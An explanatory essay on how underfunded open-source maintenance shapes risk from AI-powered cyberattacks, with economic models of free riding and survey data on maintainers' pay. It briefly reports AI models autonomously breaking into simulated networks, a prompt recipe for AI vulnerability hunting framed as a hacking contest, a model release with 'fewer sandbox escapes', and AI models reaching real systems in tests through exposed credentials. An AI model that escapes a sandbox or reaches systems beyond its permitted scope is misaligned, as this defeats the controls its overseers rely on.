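# Underfunded Software Maintenance and the Risk from AI Cyberattacks

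## What software maintenance is and why AI attackers make it matter more

Software maintenance is the work that keeps a program usable and safe after its first release. Maintainers correct faults, adapt the code to new machines and publish new versions, often for decades after the original developers have moved on. For security, their most important task is fixing vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the software's owner did not permit, such as copying a private database or running commands on a server. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each known vulnerability its own number, called a CVE, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

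### How a product comes to rest on a thousand components

Almost nobody writes a program from scratch. A company building a booking site for clinics will write the parts specific to clinics and use existing components to log users in, resize the photographs they upload and draw the calendar. These components are open source, which means anyone may use and change their code, and a developer can download one from a public registry in seconds. Components also depend on each other, so the one that resizes photographs may use another to decompress files, which in turn uses another. A developer who chooses forty components herself can end up shipping several hundred, most of which she has never heard of.

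*Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), by Black Duck, which sells tools for tracking components, covers 947 commercial codebases that the company audited between November 2024 and October 2025, some of them for acquisitions. The auditors found open source in 98% of them. The mean application contained 1,180 components, up from 911 a year earlier. A few very large products may raise that mean, and companies that commission audits are not a random sample, but the order of magnitude is probably right. About one in six components came from outside the usual package managers, for instance because a programmer pasted it in, and a company that checks only its declared list of components will miss those.

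In *Y2K 2.0*, Dash (2026) says people are comfortable with this because they assume some other user of the code has probably checked it. He thinks sharing code was mostly the right choice, since it spread the cost of writing and reviewing it over many organisations. But if every user makes the same assumption, the code may go unchecked.

Maintainers do the checking. They review the changes that others propose to a component, repair it and publish new versions. Their project is "upstream" of the products and servers that use the component. Google and Microsoft employ some of the maintainers of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across large fleets of servers. Other maintainers do the work in their spare time. The foundation behind PHP, a programming language that underpins up to 70% of websites, has one full-time employee, according to The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded'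 with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). Arguments about unpaid labour therefore apply to some open-source components far more than to others.

### One repair from start to finish

Suppose the photo component mishandles a certain kind of damaged image, so that anyone who uploads one to the clinic's site can run commands on its server.

Finding a security flaw used to take a specialist days or weeks of reading code. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, now recommends to maintainers a procedure that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described. The user asks an AI agent to rank a project's source files by how likely they are to contain vulnerabilities, then goes down the list, telling the agent for each file that it is in a hacking contest and must write up the most serious flaw. CNCF contributors have had success with this on widely available commercial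 models, and the same prompts would work for an attacker.

A well-meaning finder then reports the flaw to the maintainers privately and publishes it only once a patch is ready, which is called coordinated disclosure. If an attacker uses the flaw before a patch is available, the flaw is called a zero-day.

Next, the maintainers must confirm that the report is true, and this is the first stage where unpaid labour causes delay. A bad report can take hours or days to rule out. CNCF says its maintainers have received demonstrations that do not compile and demonstrations that attack an imitation of the program written by the AI model. Other reports describe an "attack" that only someone with full control of the machine could carry out. Reports of real and serious flaws arrive alongside these, and the people sorting them often work in their spare time. Many projects have stalled at this stage. Kubernetes,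 which has more elaborate procedures, has a large volume of reports to sort and is also starting to stall at the next stage, which suggests that adding capacity at one stage partly shifts the delay to the next.

The next stage is the patch. Writing it may take ten minutes, but it must fix the vulnerability without breaking the thousands of products that rely on the component behaving as it did before. Another maintainer should then review it, though a project may have only one. AI can draft the patch and the tests, and CNCF encourages this but holds the developer who submits the code accountable for it. Unpaid labour is the constraint at this stage too, because only someone who knows the code well can judge the draft.

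Once the patch passes review, the maintainers release a new version and announce which older versions contain the flaw. The announcement also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. Sandra Joyce, Google's head of threat intelligence, told a committee of the US Congress that attackers now use AI to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities before users can apply the patches (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*).

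The new version still has to reach servers in a form they can install. Most administrators get their software as packages built for their particular operating system. One volunteer does much of the work of building these packages for PHP, as Moren (2026) pointed out in *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer*. When PHP brought an emergency release forward in October 2026 because the CVE numbers of the flaws had begun to circulate online, the volunteer Ondřej Surý prepared the packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Packaging can also delay repairs to commercial software. The company that sells the clinic its booking site must itself put the new photo component into its product, test it and send out an update.

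Finally, the clinic either installs the update or doesn't. The installation gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation, and its length depends on the users. It can last years. Black Duck found several old vulnerabilities in jQuery, a component for web pages, in 25 to 28% of the codebases it audited, years after the patches came out. Some owners are careless, but others delay because an update can break things. A system that has fallen several versions behind needs a bigger and riskier update than one that has kept up. In the worst case, the owner runs end-of-life software, which no longer receives patches from its makers.

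An unpaid fix, as the term is used here, is a security repair that comes late or never because nobody funded the upstream work. The delay can occur at any stage from confirming the flaw to building packages. If the clinic leaves an available patch uninstalled for a year, that is not an unpaid fix, even if the clinic spends very little on computing.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The newest government test of AI attacking ability is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and by routes its designers had not planted. In April, the best result was that a model broke into a small, weakly defended network. The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing,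 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra was fully an AI attacker, meaning a system that carries out most steps of an intrusion with little human direction. On the separate skills of finding flaws and writing exploits, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts that model well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. One of these is ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and requires it to build a complete exploit, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. Anthropic reported a further improvement in finding vulnerabilities with Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos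 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

AI systems write patches too, though the statements about this are less precise. Joyce described a Google agent, CodeMender, that generates patches, validates them and applies them to software libraries, but this is a company's account of its own product and gives no success rate. Access to these abilities is uneven. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company gives the version of its newest model with looser cyber safeguards only to organisations that apply and pass verification. But the September Anthropic document also states that the public model of that month, Fable 5.1, would search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. The AI Security Institute found that recent models of this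 kind do about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, something close to the December result could be available to anyone by the middle of 2027.

### The claim and its rivals

In October 2026, after the PHP emergency, Quintin (2026) wrote in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that critical systems depend on a few volunteers working in their free time. The article, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said corporations should give such projects both money and people. Appeals like this one rest on the claim that much of the risk from AI attackers arises because the people who fix software are unpaid.

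AI has made software flaws easy for both defenders and attackers to find, while the time available to repair them has stayed roughly the same. If a project receives reports of ten real flaws a week and its volunteers can repair four, the backlog grows by six a week. An attacker with the same tools can rediscover any flaw in that backlog. On this view, funding maintainers improves security directly, because it lets them repair more flaws each week.

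"Much" here refers to an attributable share, the part of a risk that would disappear if one cause were removed and all else stayed the same. Attributable shares need not add up to 100%. An intruder might log in to the clinic's network with a stolen password and then take over a server through an unpatched flaw. Removing either cause would have stopped him, so the whole incident counts toward each cause's share.

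One rival explanation is that the main problem lies with users. In the November 2026 annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. The agency observed that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws whose patches are available but not installed in time (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If that is typical, paying maintainers would produce more patches, but users would often fail to install them in time. These users may also be short of money. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, told the same congressional hearing as Joyce that small water, energy and health operators with weak defences may now become worth attacking, because automation saves the effort that used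 to deter skilled attackers.

Attackers may also mostly not need a flaw in the code. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Patching an open source component would not have kept them out in those cases. Across intrusions generally, though, Google's investigators find that exploits are the most common way in, according to Joyce. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because an exploit may use a flaw in a commercial product, or one that the maintainers patched long ago.

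The last opposing view is that repairs are the bottleneck now but won't be for long. Joyce argued that agents such as CodeMender effectively eliminate "the human bottleneck" by producing and applying patches at machine speed. If so, a fund that spends five years hiring maintainers is solving a problem that will be gone in two. Google's account and CNCF's differ on the review stage. An AI-drafted patch saves a volunteer nearly all the work if she can safely accept it without close review, but little if she must still spend an evening checking that it breaks nothing.

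The causes of the risk are disputed, and much of the risk is still a forecast. Horne says the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month of 2026. But Martin reported that, as of November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028.

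### A narrow and a wide measure

People who say that neglected maintenance exposes the world to AI attackers often mean different things by maintenance. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* combines two of these meanings. It attributes the PHP trouble to the project's lack of staff, then calls this the tip of an iceberg of services running old, unsupported versions. When Horne complained of decades of "tech on the cheap", he meant organisations that keep end-of-life systems running and put off upgrades to save money. The NCSC likewise expects the coming patches to address "decades of technical debt", according to the subtitle of its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Volunteer maintainers are a small part of the problem that Horne and the NCSC describe.

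The narrow measure counts only unpaid fixes upstream, while the wide measure counts all deferred maintenance, including updates that users skip and end-of-life systems they keep. An old version of a component counts only in the wide measure if it has a supported successor, because the user could move to that version. If the last maintainer has left and no supported version exists, the missing patch is an unpaid fix and counts in both measures.

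The narrow and wide shares of the risk can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers for the clinic shows. An attacker discovers the flaw in the photo component on the day a researcher reports it. The volunteers take eight weeks to release a patch, instead of the two a paid team would have needed. The clinic takes another ten weeks to install it, when a prompt owner would have taken one. The clinic is exposed for eighteen weeks, of which six are due to unpaid labour upstream and nine to its own delay. If an attack is equally likely in any week, the narrow share, which counts only the six weeks, is a third of the risk, and the wide share, which also counts the nine, is five-sixths.

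Attacks are not equally likely in every week. Once the patch is published, every other attacker can use it to find the flaw, so the weeks after release are more dangerous and the narrow share is smaller. AI also has the opposite effect, because it lets more attackers find the flaw for themselves during the eight weeks when the clinic has nothing to install. A grant to the component's maintainers could remove six of those weeks, but the clinic or its supplier would have to pay to shorten the nine that follow.

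## What economic theory predicts about paying for shared software

Faster repairs to the photo component would help the clinic, its supplier and every other user, but each of them gains more if someone else pays, a problem economists call free riding. Economic models predict that users who decide separately will usually buy too little maintenance, but the size of the predicted shortfall varies between models. A short calculation can test the assumptions that determine how much of the extra risk from AI attackers comes from this shortfall.

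### Losses that fall on someone else

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), blamed insecurity at least as much on bad incentives as on bad technology. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), attribute the carelessness of British bank staff to moral hazard, since the staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

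Open source further separates the people who can prevent a loss from the people who suffer it. If the photo component fails, the clinic's patients lose their privacy and the clinic loses money. The maintainers, who may be unpaid, lose very little, so if they are careful, it is for reasons other than the size of the clinic's losses.

A cost that falls on people outside a decision is an externality. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian noticed one in the market for antivirus software. People who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computers would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Camp and Wolfram compared insecure machines to air pollution and proposed tradable vulnerability credits, like carbon credits, according to *Information Security Economics*. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity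 to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that externalities may lead firms to rationally underinvest in security. If so, better information about the danger won't be enough, because a firm that understands its own risk perfectly will still spend too little from everyone else's point of view.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Another problem arises even when the buyer bears the whole loss. George Akerlof described it using the market for used cars. In Anderson's version, there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000, and only lemons are sold.

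Software buyers may be worse off than car buyers because often even the vendor doesn't know how secure a product is, as Anderson and Moore point out. Buyers won't pay extra for protection they can't verify, so vendors have little reason to provide it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, derives the same underinvestment from a formal model in which clients can't observe what a firm spends on security.

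The same problem affects products built from open source components. The components are free and anyone can read their code, but hardly any buyer reads the code of a thousand components. Suppose one supplier of booking sites gives $50,000 a year to the maintainers of its components and a rival gives nothing. The clinic sees no difference between the two products, so the first supplier can't charge more. Certification might help, though Anderson distrusted schemes in which the vendor pays for the evaluation, because the vendor can choose the most lenient evaluator. Even a perfect certificate would do little here, because the rival ships the same components and the first supplier's money makes both products safer.

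### Varian's three cases

Varian models that last difficulty in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Two users of a system contribute effort x₁ and x₂. The system works with probability P, which rises with effort, but by less with each additional unit. User 1 gains v₁ if the system works, and each unit of effort costs her c₁, so her expected payoff is v₁P − c₁x₁. User 2's payoff has the same form. The outcome depends on how the two efforts combine.

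With total effort, P depends on the sum x₁ + x₂. User 1 adds effort until the benefit to her of another unit equals its cost, so v₁P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁, where P′ is the gain in P per unit of added effort. Because only the sum appears in this equation, she has a target for total effort and supplies whatever the other user does not. The user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost has the highest target. When that user meets it, everyone else's target is also met, so they contribute nothing.

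If the two users decided together, they would count the benefits to both and give the work to whoever could do it at lower cost, continuing until (v₁ + v₂)P′ equals that cost. Acting separately, they always supply too little, and sometimes the user with the higher cost does the work. If users are identical, adding more of them doesn't change the total they supply separately but raises the total they should supply, so a popular component falls further short of its ideal budget than an obscure one.

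In the weakest-link case, P depends on the smaller of the two efforts. Neither user gains by exceeding the other, so both make the same effort. Many levels of equal effort are stable, including zero, since nobody gains by raising effort alone. Varian thinks the natural outcome is the highest of these levels, which is set by the user with the lowest benefit-cost ratio. If the users are identical, this is also the level they would have chosen together, so free riding does no damage.

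With the best shot, only the larger effort counts. One user does everything, and Varian's conclusions are the same as for total effort.

Anderson and Moore treat programming as a weakest-link task, because the most careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability. They treat testing as a total-effort task, and conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. Maintenance divides in a similar way. Searching old code for flaws and checking incoming reports look like total-effort tasks, since every hour of competent work helps, largely regardless of who does it. Writing a patch is closer to a best-shot task, because one good patch serves every user and additional mediocre ones add nothing. Reviewing new changes is a weakest-link task, because the least careful reviewer can let a flaw through.

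A product assembled from components also resembles the weakest-link case, because a flaw in any one component can let an attacker in. Black Duck found an average of 1,180 components per application. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an attacker in, a product with that many components would have a 69.3% chance of containing at least one way in. Making the ten best-known components perfect would lower that chance to 69.0%.

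Installing patches fits none of the three cases well. The clinic gets most of the benefit of its own updates, so free riding explains much less of the failure to install patches than of the shortage of labour upstream.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 firms rely on a component whose reliability depends on their total effort. The probability of a failure in a given year is e^(−X), where X is the total number of units of effort, each costing $100,000. A failure costs each firm $1 million.

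A firm acting alone minimizes the sum of its expected loss and its spending, $1,000,000 × e^(−X) + $100,000 × X, where X is the number of units it buys. It stops buying when another unit would save only what it costs, which happens when the chance of failure, e^(−X), has fallen to 10%. By then the firm has bought 2.3 units for $230,000. The other 999 firms see this and buy nothing.

If the firms acted jointly, they would weigh the full $1 billion loss and keep spending until e^(−X) = 0.0001. That takes 9.2 units and leaves a 0.01% chance of failure. The total cost is $921,000, or $921 per firm, and each firm's expected loss falls from $100,000 to $100. No firm could get this protection for $921 by paying on its own.

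If AI attackers halve the effect of effort and spending stays the same, the probability of failure becomes e^(−X/2). With 2.3 units, the risk rises from 10% to about 32%, an increase of 21.6 percentage points. With 9.2 units, it rises from 0.01% to 1%, an increase of about one point. The attributable share, meaning the part of the first increase that depends on underinvestment, is therefore about 95%.

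The table gives the same calculation under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Failure risk before and after AI, firms separate | Failure risk before and after AI, firms joint | Share of increase due to underinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves the effect of effort | 10% → 32% | 0.01% → 1% | 95% |
| The same, but firms then adjust their spending | 10% → 20% | 0.01% → 0.02% | 99.9% |
| Risk falls more slowly with effort, as 1/(1+X) | 32% → 48% | 1% → 2% | 94% |
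| Volunteers supply 5 units free | 0.7% → 8% | 0.01% → 1% | 87% |
| One of the firms would lose $100 million | 0.1% → 3% | 0.01% → 1% | 69% |
| AI also finds flaws that no effort removes | 10% → 45% | 0.01% → 21% | 41% |

The shape of the curve hardly matters. A single large user matters more, because it buys 6.9 units for its own benefit, which also protects everyone else. The biggest change is in the last row, where some flaws are assumed to be beyond any maintainer's reach and AI attackers successfully use one of them in a fifth of years. Joint funding still prevents a good deal of harm in that case, but most of the increase in harm remains. If such attacks succeeded in more than a fifth of years, joint funding would prevent an even smaller share of the increase.

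### Can effort remove the flaws?

Anderson argued that a defender who repairs flaws one by one will always miss some. He imagined a version of Windows with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, has ten million hours and finds many more, but probably not Paddy's. Anderson puts the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug at 10%, but his figures actually give 1%, which strengthens his argument.

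That result depends on how much testing Brian can do. With ten billion hours' worth of automated searching, a thousand times his original budget, he would miss about 45 of the million bugs by the same arithmetic. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a more general result by Garfinkel and Dafoe. Extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, because the attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed. It tends to help the defender when both invest heavily, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and the defender can plausibly find them all. Some of the flaws that "no effort removes" may therefore be removable with a larger budget than anyone has now.

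Somebody must still repair what the search finds. Anderson joked that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft would start filtering out his messages, and a volunteer project would reach that point much sooner. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI is making candidate reports easy to produce while maintainers still have little time to review them. In the worked example, if AI halved the price of a unit of effort as well as its effect, a lone firm would buy 4.6 units for the same $230,000 and the risk would stay at 10%. AI raises the risk in the model only to the extent that it helps attackers more than it lowers the cost of the whole repair.

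### Attackers who respond

The analysis so far has assumed that the threat from attackers is fixed. Varian's paper also has a version in which an attacker chooses his own effort and the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost per unit of effort to potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep him away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

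With the numbers above, a lone firm's ratio is $100,000 to $1 million, or 0.1. Suppose an attacker pays $200,000 a unit for a prize of $1 million. His ratio is 0.2, higher than the firm's, so he stays away. If AI cuts his cost to $20,000, his ratio falls to 0.02 and he attacks, even though the firm is no more careless. The 1,000 firms acting together have a ratio of 0.0001, which would deter him again. But a shared component can also pool the prize. If one flaw in it lets him rob all 1,000 firms, his prize is $1 billion and his ratio is 0.00002, which is lower than theirs.

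*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI to erode existing defences. When a defender has invested more, there is more to erode, so attackers gain more from buying additional AI. If real attackers behave this way, well-funded components will attract stronger attacks than neglected ones. The worked example assumes that both face the same AI, so it would overstate what funding would achieve.

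### The Gordon-Loeb bound

A common rule of thumb for companies, to spend at most 37% of the expected loss on security, comes from a model without free riding. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models one firm protecting one set of information. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. Spending z more lowers p to S(z). The firm's net benefit is (p − S(z))L − z, and it should stop spending when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

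Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of S, the best z never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss pL. In one family, risk falls exponentially, so S(z) = p·e^(−kz), where k measures how productive the spending is. The best z is then ln(kpL)/k. Dividing this by the expected loss gives ln(m)/m, where m = kpL. The maximum of ln(m)/m is 1/e, at m = e. The lone firm in the worked example has m = 10 and spends 23% of its expected loss. For some functions in the other family, the ceiling is only 25%.

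The bound does not always hold. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that later work showed it holds whenever S is log-convex. Roughly, this means that each additional dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson built functions that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples start from threats that a firm can remove entirely for a finite price, so the last dollars are worth a lot. Hausken had already shown that the bound can fail for S-shaped curves, on which early spending achieves little. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later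 account of the model, accepts that the rule can fail in such cases.

Software maintenance could easily be one of them. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has some security staff and can buy a little more protection with a little more money. When a component has lost its last maintainer, somebody may have to spend months learning the code before the risk falls at all. Gordon and Loeb note, however, that the bound still holds when some risk would remain at any level of spending. The model also covers a single moment, though *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) reworks it in continuous time.

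For shared software, the more serious limitation is that L includes only the firm's own loss. In the worked example, the 37% rule caps a lone firm's spending at $368,000, while the joint optimum is $921,000. If L included all 1,000 firms' losses, or $1 billion, the joint optimum would be less than 0.1% of L and well within the rule. So a firm can follow the rule and still leave the component badly underfunded. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so their model doesn't cover some of the power and water systems that people worry about most.

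L includes the probability of an attack, which AI may change faster than budgets adjust. If the firm in the example had faced only a one-in-ten chance of attack, its expected loss would have been $100,000 and it would have been right to buy no protection. Murphy and Stone think many companies have made roughly this calculation, and they cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Cheaper attacks undermine that calculation, but Murphy and Stone expect many of these companies to spend more only after suffering serious damage.

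### Why people maintain software without pay

A theory of free riding has to explain why so much open-source software exists. Varian's total-effort model predicts that the user with the most to gain relative to cost will do all the work. Kubernetes fits this loosely, since companies pay its maintainers, but the model predicts that only one company would pay. PHP fits badly, because its foundation is barely staffed even though some of the websites that run on PHP must belong to companies with a great deal to lose.

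Volunteers contribute partly because they get more from the work than protection against failure. They may use the software themselves, enjoy the programming or want the reputation. In the model, their cost of effort is then very low, or even negative. This better explains why people write interesting new features than why they would spend an evening on a false report written by an AI model. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) suggests that well-meaning people who find flaws may also gain less from reporting them as backlogs grow, because maintainers are less likely to fix them.

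The order in which users decide may also matter. Varian shows that if one user commits first and the other can see it, the one who cares more may contribute nothing and leave the work to the one who cares less. With the costs in the worked example, a company would still prefer to contribute nothing even with nearly five times as much at stake as the other user. The component ends up less reliable than if both had chosen at the same time. This seems similar to a large company using a component for years without paying while a small user or a volunteer maintains it.

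Free labour also weakens companies' reasons to pay. If volunteers supply 5 units, as in the table, the firms add nothing, because a lone firm would buy only 2.3. When AI halves the effect of effort, the risk rises twelvefold, to 8%, but the firms still add nothing, because a lone firm would want only 3.2 units in total. In this model, companies will not necessarily start paying as AI attackers improve, even if they see the danger clearly.

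The same logic applies to grants. If a lone firm is buying 2.3 units and a public fund adds one, the firm can cut back to 1.3 and leave the total unchanged. Outside money raises the total only after it has replaced everything the firm was paying. Where volunteers do all the work, there is no company money to replace, so the whole grant adds to the total unless the volunteers respond by doing less.

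## How much maintenance is paid for, according to surveys and valuations

A grant can add to the work on a component or merely replace company money, depending on who pays for that work now. Nobody keeps a register of who pays, so researchers have asked maintainers what they earn and companies what they spend. They have also looked for important packages whose faults stay open too long.

### Maintainers who earn nothing

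The most frequently quoted figure is that 60% of maintainers are unpaid. It comes from a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that partners with maintainers and pays them. As Grams (2024) explains in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, each respondent had to pick one of four descriptions. Unpaid hobbyists made up 60% of respondents, the same as in 2023, with 16% not wanting pay and 44% saying they would appreciate it. Another 24% were semi-professionals, who earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% were professionals, who earned most or all of it that way.

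Later in the questionnaire, Tidelift asked about sources of income and allowed multiple answers. This time only 47% said they earned nothing from maintenance. Grams (2024), in *Who's paying the maintainers?*, suspects that the difference is mostly people who receive a little money, but too little to consider themselves even semi-professional. A quarter of respondents had income from donation programmes such as GitHub Sponsors, and 24% had an employer who made maintenance an explicit part of their job. Only 3% received money from open source foundations and 1% from governments.

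Both figures depend on who answered. About 30% of respondents were Tidelift's own partners, surely a far higher share than among maintainers in general. Leaving out the 19% who reported income from Tidelift would raise the share who earn nothing from 47% to 58%. The survey could also overstate how many maintainers are unpaid, since a volunteer with a grievance about money has more reason to respond than an engineer whom Google pays to work on Kubernetes. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* compares Tidelift's survey with the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey, in which slightly over half of the respondents received pay. Asia is also thinly represented in Tidelift's survey, where 86% of maintainers were European or North American, according to a forum post titled *Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report*.

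A more basic problem is that Tidelift counted people, who differ in how much work they do. According to the same forum post, 78% of unpaid hobbyists work ten hours a week or less. If hobbyists averaged 5 hours a week, semi-professionals 15 and professionals 35, then with Tidelift's percentages hobbyists would do only about 28% of the work. These hours are invented, but they show that most maintenance could be paid for even if most maintainers are unpaid. Tidelift also gave a hobbyist whose package has ten users the same weight as someone who maintains a component in thousands of products.

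The 2024 edition appears to be the latest survey of maintainers' pay. More than 700 people responded to the survey for the Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026), but they were users of open source. The pay figures are therefore two years old, and the work has changed since. Maintainers must now judge a growing volume of AI-written code, according to an analysis for the Association for Computing Machinery described in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Figures for the whole ecosystem are hard to collect because each project governs itself.

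### Components with one maintainer

In Tidelift's survey, 61% of unpaid maintainers were the only maintainer of their project, compared with 26% of paid maintainers. These figures imply that nearly half of all respondents worked alone. FOSSlife's *Most Open Source Software Maintainers Are Unpaid* reports a similar share, 44%, from an earlier Tidelift survey.

The share of components with a single maintainer is probably higher than the share of surveyed maintainers who work alone, because a component with ten maintainers has ten chances of appearing in a survey. If 100 components had one maintainer each and 10 components had ten each, half of the maintainers would work alone, but 91% of the components would depend on one person.

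A lone maintainer has nobody to review her changes. According to Grams, the group that writes SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, wanted to require two people to review every change but left this out of version 1.0 because so many projects could not meet it.

Paid maintainers also report spending more time on security than unpaid ones, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. Tidelift (2024) calculates that paid maintainers are 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift's chief executive, whose company has a commercial interest in the claim, takes this as evidence that paying maintainers improves security. But a large, well-run project may attract both money and careful people. Grams raises the same problem about co-maintainers, since pay may help a project recruit them,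 or a project big enough to have several may find it easier to raise money.

Pay is also not the main reason maintainers give for leaving. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 58% had quit a project or considered it. The most common reasons were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said the pay did not make the work worthwhile. A salary might help with competing priorities if it let someone give up another job, but it would do less for someone who has lost interest.

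### What organisations spend

Companies support open source mostly by letting employees work on it. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle et al., 2024), a joint project of Harvard, GitHub and the Linux Foundation, surveyed organisations and received 501 responses. Only 159 respondents gave enough detail to value their contributions, which came to $1.7 billion a year. Labour made up 86% of this and cash the rest.

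To value the labour, the researchers multiplied the number of employees who work on open source by the share of their time they spend on it, then by 1,920 hours a year and $45 an hour. One organisation, with the equivalent of 7,200 full-time developers, accounts for 43% of the total. The average contribution was $194,000 among the 47 organisations that stated their hours directly, compared with $12.9 million among the 112 whose hours the researchers estimated from staff numbers. This may be because small organisations find it easier to count hours, but the size of the gap is a reason to treat the total as rough. The report's figure for the median organisation, $520,600, adds the median labour contribution to the median cash contribution, which come from partly different groups of organisations.

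If the world's roughly 21,000 contributing organisations all gave as much as the respondents, the total would be over $225 billion, about what all software developers in the United States earn. Because the sample leaned towards big contributors, Boysel and colleagues reweighted it to match the pattern of public code changes by organisations' employees on GitHub, and estimated $7.7 billion a year. Other assumptions about wages and the number of organisations gave totals from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion.

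No one knows how much of this money pays for security or upkeep. When the researchers asked what kinds of code contribution organisations make, 18% of the answers were general maintenance, 19% bug reports, 19% new features and 6% security audits. These percentages measure how often organisations chose each answer, not how much they spent on it. Organisations were slightly more likely to contribute to projects they run themselves than to the upstream projects they depend on. One respondent complained that funders "like to pay for new features but not closing issues".

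*Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million of the cash by recipient. Contractors received 57%, foundations, projects and communities 37%, and individual maintainers 4%, or about $6.5 million. Maintainers earn more than this in total, because some of the employees whose wages make up the labour total are maintainers, and some of the contractors may be too.

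Money is also spread very unevenly between institutions. According to Zorz, the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026) finds strong asymmetries in participation and geographic concentration in a sample of more than 49,000 users of GitHub's donation system.

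### Why a high value is not a shortfall

Arguments for funding often cite a much larger number, $8.8 trillion. It comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. The Linux Foundation sponsored the research, as Whitacre notes in the critical essay *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024).

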